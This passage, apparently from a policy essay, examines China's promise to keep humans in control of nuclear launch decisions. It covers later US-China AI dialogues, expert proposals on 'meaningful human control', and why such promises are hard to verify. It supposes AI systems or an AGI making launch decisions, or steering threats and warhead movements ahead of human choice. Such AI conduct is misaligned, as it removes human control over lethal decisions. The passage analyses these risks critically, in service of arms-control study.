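The sentence is ambiguous even about the launch itself. A modern copy of the Soviet Dead Hand would probably comply, since Dead Hand still required people to act before anything launched. A government might even argue that a fully automatic trigger complies, because its leader had decided in advance what should happen if bombs fell. That argument would be weak, because the leader couldn't reconsider, but the wording doesn't settle the question. An AGI with discretion over whether to fire would be a clearer breach, since the machine would be making the decision.

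### Broader promises about military AI

Chinese officials have since spoken more about military AI in general than about nuclear weapons. According to Yuan, the government said in its November 2025 arms control white paper that humans should bear ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control.

The word "relevant" could exclude many weapons. In a 2022 paper for UN talks in Geneva, China listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. It would be lethal, run without human intervention from start to finish, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways its makers didn't expect. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a drone swarm with an off switch would be acceptable even if no one supervised it.

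On 11 March 2026, China's Ministry of National Defense, in *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, responded to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned against letting AI influence war decisions too much and against giving algorithms power over life and death. He said this could lead to a loss of control like the one in *The Terminator*. The ministry's English text adds that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, but this clause is not in the Chinese text. The translator may have borrowed it from the white paper. Neither version mentions nuclear weapons, and most of the answer is criticism of the United States.

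China is also selective about the forums it works in. Yuan reports that China declines to be bound by declarations from the international Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits, and that some analysts think it wants to keep as much freedom as possible to develop military AI. The United States also stayed out of the summits' February 2026 declaration. China prefers to work through the United Nations, where member states adopted two resolutions on military AI in November 2025, partly about its use in nuclear systems. Such resolutions are recommendations and don't bind even the countries that vote for them. In a UN debate on conventional weapons in October 2025, the Chinese delegation called for restraint in developing AI weapons and for more dialogue.

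### Talks with Trump

China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, in Beijing, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to hold such talks again, according to CISS.

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also set up a regular dialogue. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The new name covers AI in general, so an agreement about "super intelligence" isn't necessarily about machines that surpass people. Xinhua, China's state news agency, was still using "artificial intelligence" in November.

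Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't define "incident". Suppose a Chinese AI agent strays into an American power company's network and leaves ten minutes later. If Washington regards that as an incident and Beijing doesn't, the Americans will wait for a call that nobody in Beijing thinks is necessary. Qi suggests using such a channel only to establish whether something has gone wrong and whether it is still spreading, not to settle who was to blame. The first message would give the time of the event, the sectors affected, a rough level of confidence about who caused it, any signs of disguise, and the steps taken to contain it.

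Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military AI.

The American version was more specific. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That surely includes a nuclear strike, and it goes further than Lima by also covering conventional war. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", because an officer who only reads out a computer's order is still involved. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans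 in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

| Date | Who said it | What humans should control | Does the wording name nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| November 2025 | Chinese government white paper | "All relevant weapons systems" | No |
| March 2026 | Chinese defence ministry | Military uses of AI | No |
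| November 2026 | Xi, in Xinhua's account | AI | No |
| November 2026 | Bessent | The launch of major military operations (a human must be "involved") | No |

Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI. It also sets no timetable, and Putin said it wouldn't force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

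Shenzhen produced separate understandings on AI and nuclear weapons, so the Lima sentence is still the only one that covers both. A treaty looks unlikely for now. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan). In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

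### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Shortly before the Washington summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University published more precise ideas in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang asks for more. He wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and the military hotline for AI incidents (AsiaOne).

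Under these proposals, as AsiaOne summarises them, a president could still order an AI-enabled attack on the other side's nuclear command network. Such an attack might be more frightening than an autonomous one because it would be deliberate. According to Yuan, Beijing has suggested broader agreements not to use AI-enabled weapons against each other's strategic assets at all. This would suit Beijing because it fears for its missiles, and Washington is unlikely to accept it for that reason.

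Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same phrase to justify different amounts of autonomy. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese teams in the unofficial dialogue wrote separate glossaries so that each could see what the other meant. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) found that they had not finalised a shared one, and that "meaningful human control" was missing from the American terms. The Pentagon's rule sets a similarly vague standard, requiring "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force.

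Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. If the two governments discussed them, the arms control department of China's foreign ministry would be the clear choice to represent China, because it handles both nuclear weapons and AI. In Washington, several agencies share those responsibilities.

### Why nobody can check

Arms control has usually relied on counting large objects, such as missile silos, which take months to build and show up in satellite photographs. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year and check how many warheads were on a particular missile.

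Software has none of these properties. A program that recommends a launch might differ from one that orders it by a single setting, which an engineer could change soon after the inspectors left. To be sure there was no other copy, inspectors would have to search every computer in the nuclear command system, and no country would let a rival do that because the rival would also learn how to attack the system. Sun accepts that secrecy, mistrust and the difficulty of verification rule out much openness in the near term, and recommends that the two governments build on the principle they already share.

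Even with perfect access to the software, inspectors couldn't verify the promise from it alone, because the promise is about people. If they learned that Chinese officers had accepted 98 of the system's last 100 assessments, they couldn't tell whether the system was very good or nobody was checking it. A drill that included 20 deliberately wrong assessments could help them find out. If the officers rejected 18, people would be exercising control. If they rejected only two, the system would in effect be making the decisions, even though a person approved every step and China was keeping its promise.

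A government could run this test on its own crews and should want the results. But it could coach the officers before demonstrating the test to a rival, and officers would feel more pressure to defer to a machine in a real crisis than in any drill.

The best evidence that no machine can launch most of China's nuclear weapons is that most of the warheads are in storage, where software can't launch them. Outsiders can also watch for signs that this is changing. If China loads its new silos and prepares to launch on warning, this safeguard will weaken, and other countries will have to rely more on China's promise of human control, which they can't check.

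### Why the promise is still worth having

Xi would lose some of his own power if an AGI had launch authority, so he has an obvious reason to keep the promise. That makes verification less important, since it matters most when a country would gain by cheating. For the same reason, the promise may not have changed Chinese behaviour much.

The promise makes cheating less useful. An automatic retaliation system deters only an enemy who knows about it, and China would now have to contradict Xi to announce one. A secret system might still let leaders wait to see whether a doubtful warning of attack was real.

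The promise may also ease each side's fears a little. Yuan writes that the major nuclear powers are pursuing AI for nuclear command partly because they assume the others are doing so. If American planners think China is about to automate its response, they have more reason to automate theirs faster. Making the promise publicly weakens that reason, especially if officials keep repeating the promise. A Chinese engineer or officer who objects to an automated launch system can also cite it, since Xi agreed to it.

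Others want to build on the promise. Breaking Defense (2025) carried a proposal to extend it to more nuclear powers and have the two governments work out how to implement and verify it. Russia would be the most useful addition, since it inherited Dead Hand. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank where Stokes works, urged Trump to reaffirm the promise and let experts discuss what it means in practice. Sun also suggests applying it to conventional weapons powerful enough to have a strategic effect, once the two sides agree on which those are.

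The promise doesn't guarantee Xi accurate information or more than a few minutes to think, so an American president who takes it to mean that Chinese leaders will consider any launch carefully could be badly wrong.

### What China has left open

Xi's promise rules out giving an AGI the authority to decide on a nuclear strike. Two months later, Rong and Hu warned that AGI would be a much weaker deterrent without the authority to fire. If that is true of nuclear weapons, Xi had already accepted a weaker deterrent than AGI could otherwise provide.

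China can still build an AGI and let its enemies worry about what the AGI might invent. It can use one to track submarines, run cyberattacks or direct drones, subject to its much vaguer promises about human control of weapons. It can also ask one whether an attack is under way and how to respond.

The promise also concerns the *use* of nuclear weapons, while most of *weishe* happens before then. An AGI could choose the threats and recommend moving warheads out of storage as a warning. China could even let it order that move without clearly breaking the Lima promise, although China says it leaves such orders to the Central Military Commission. The AGI might therefore have done most of the bargaining before Xi had to decide whether to launch.
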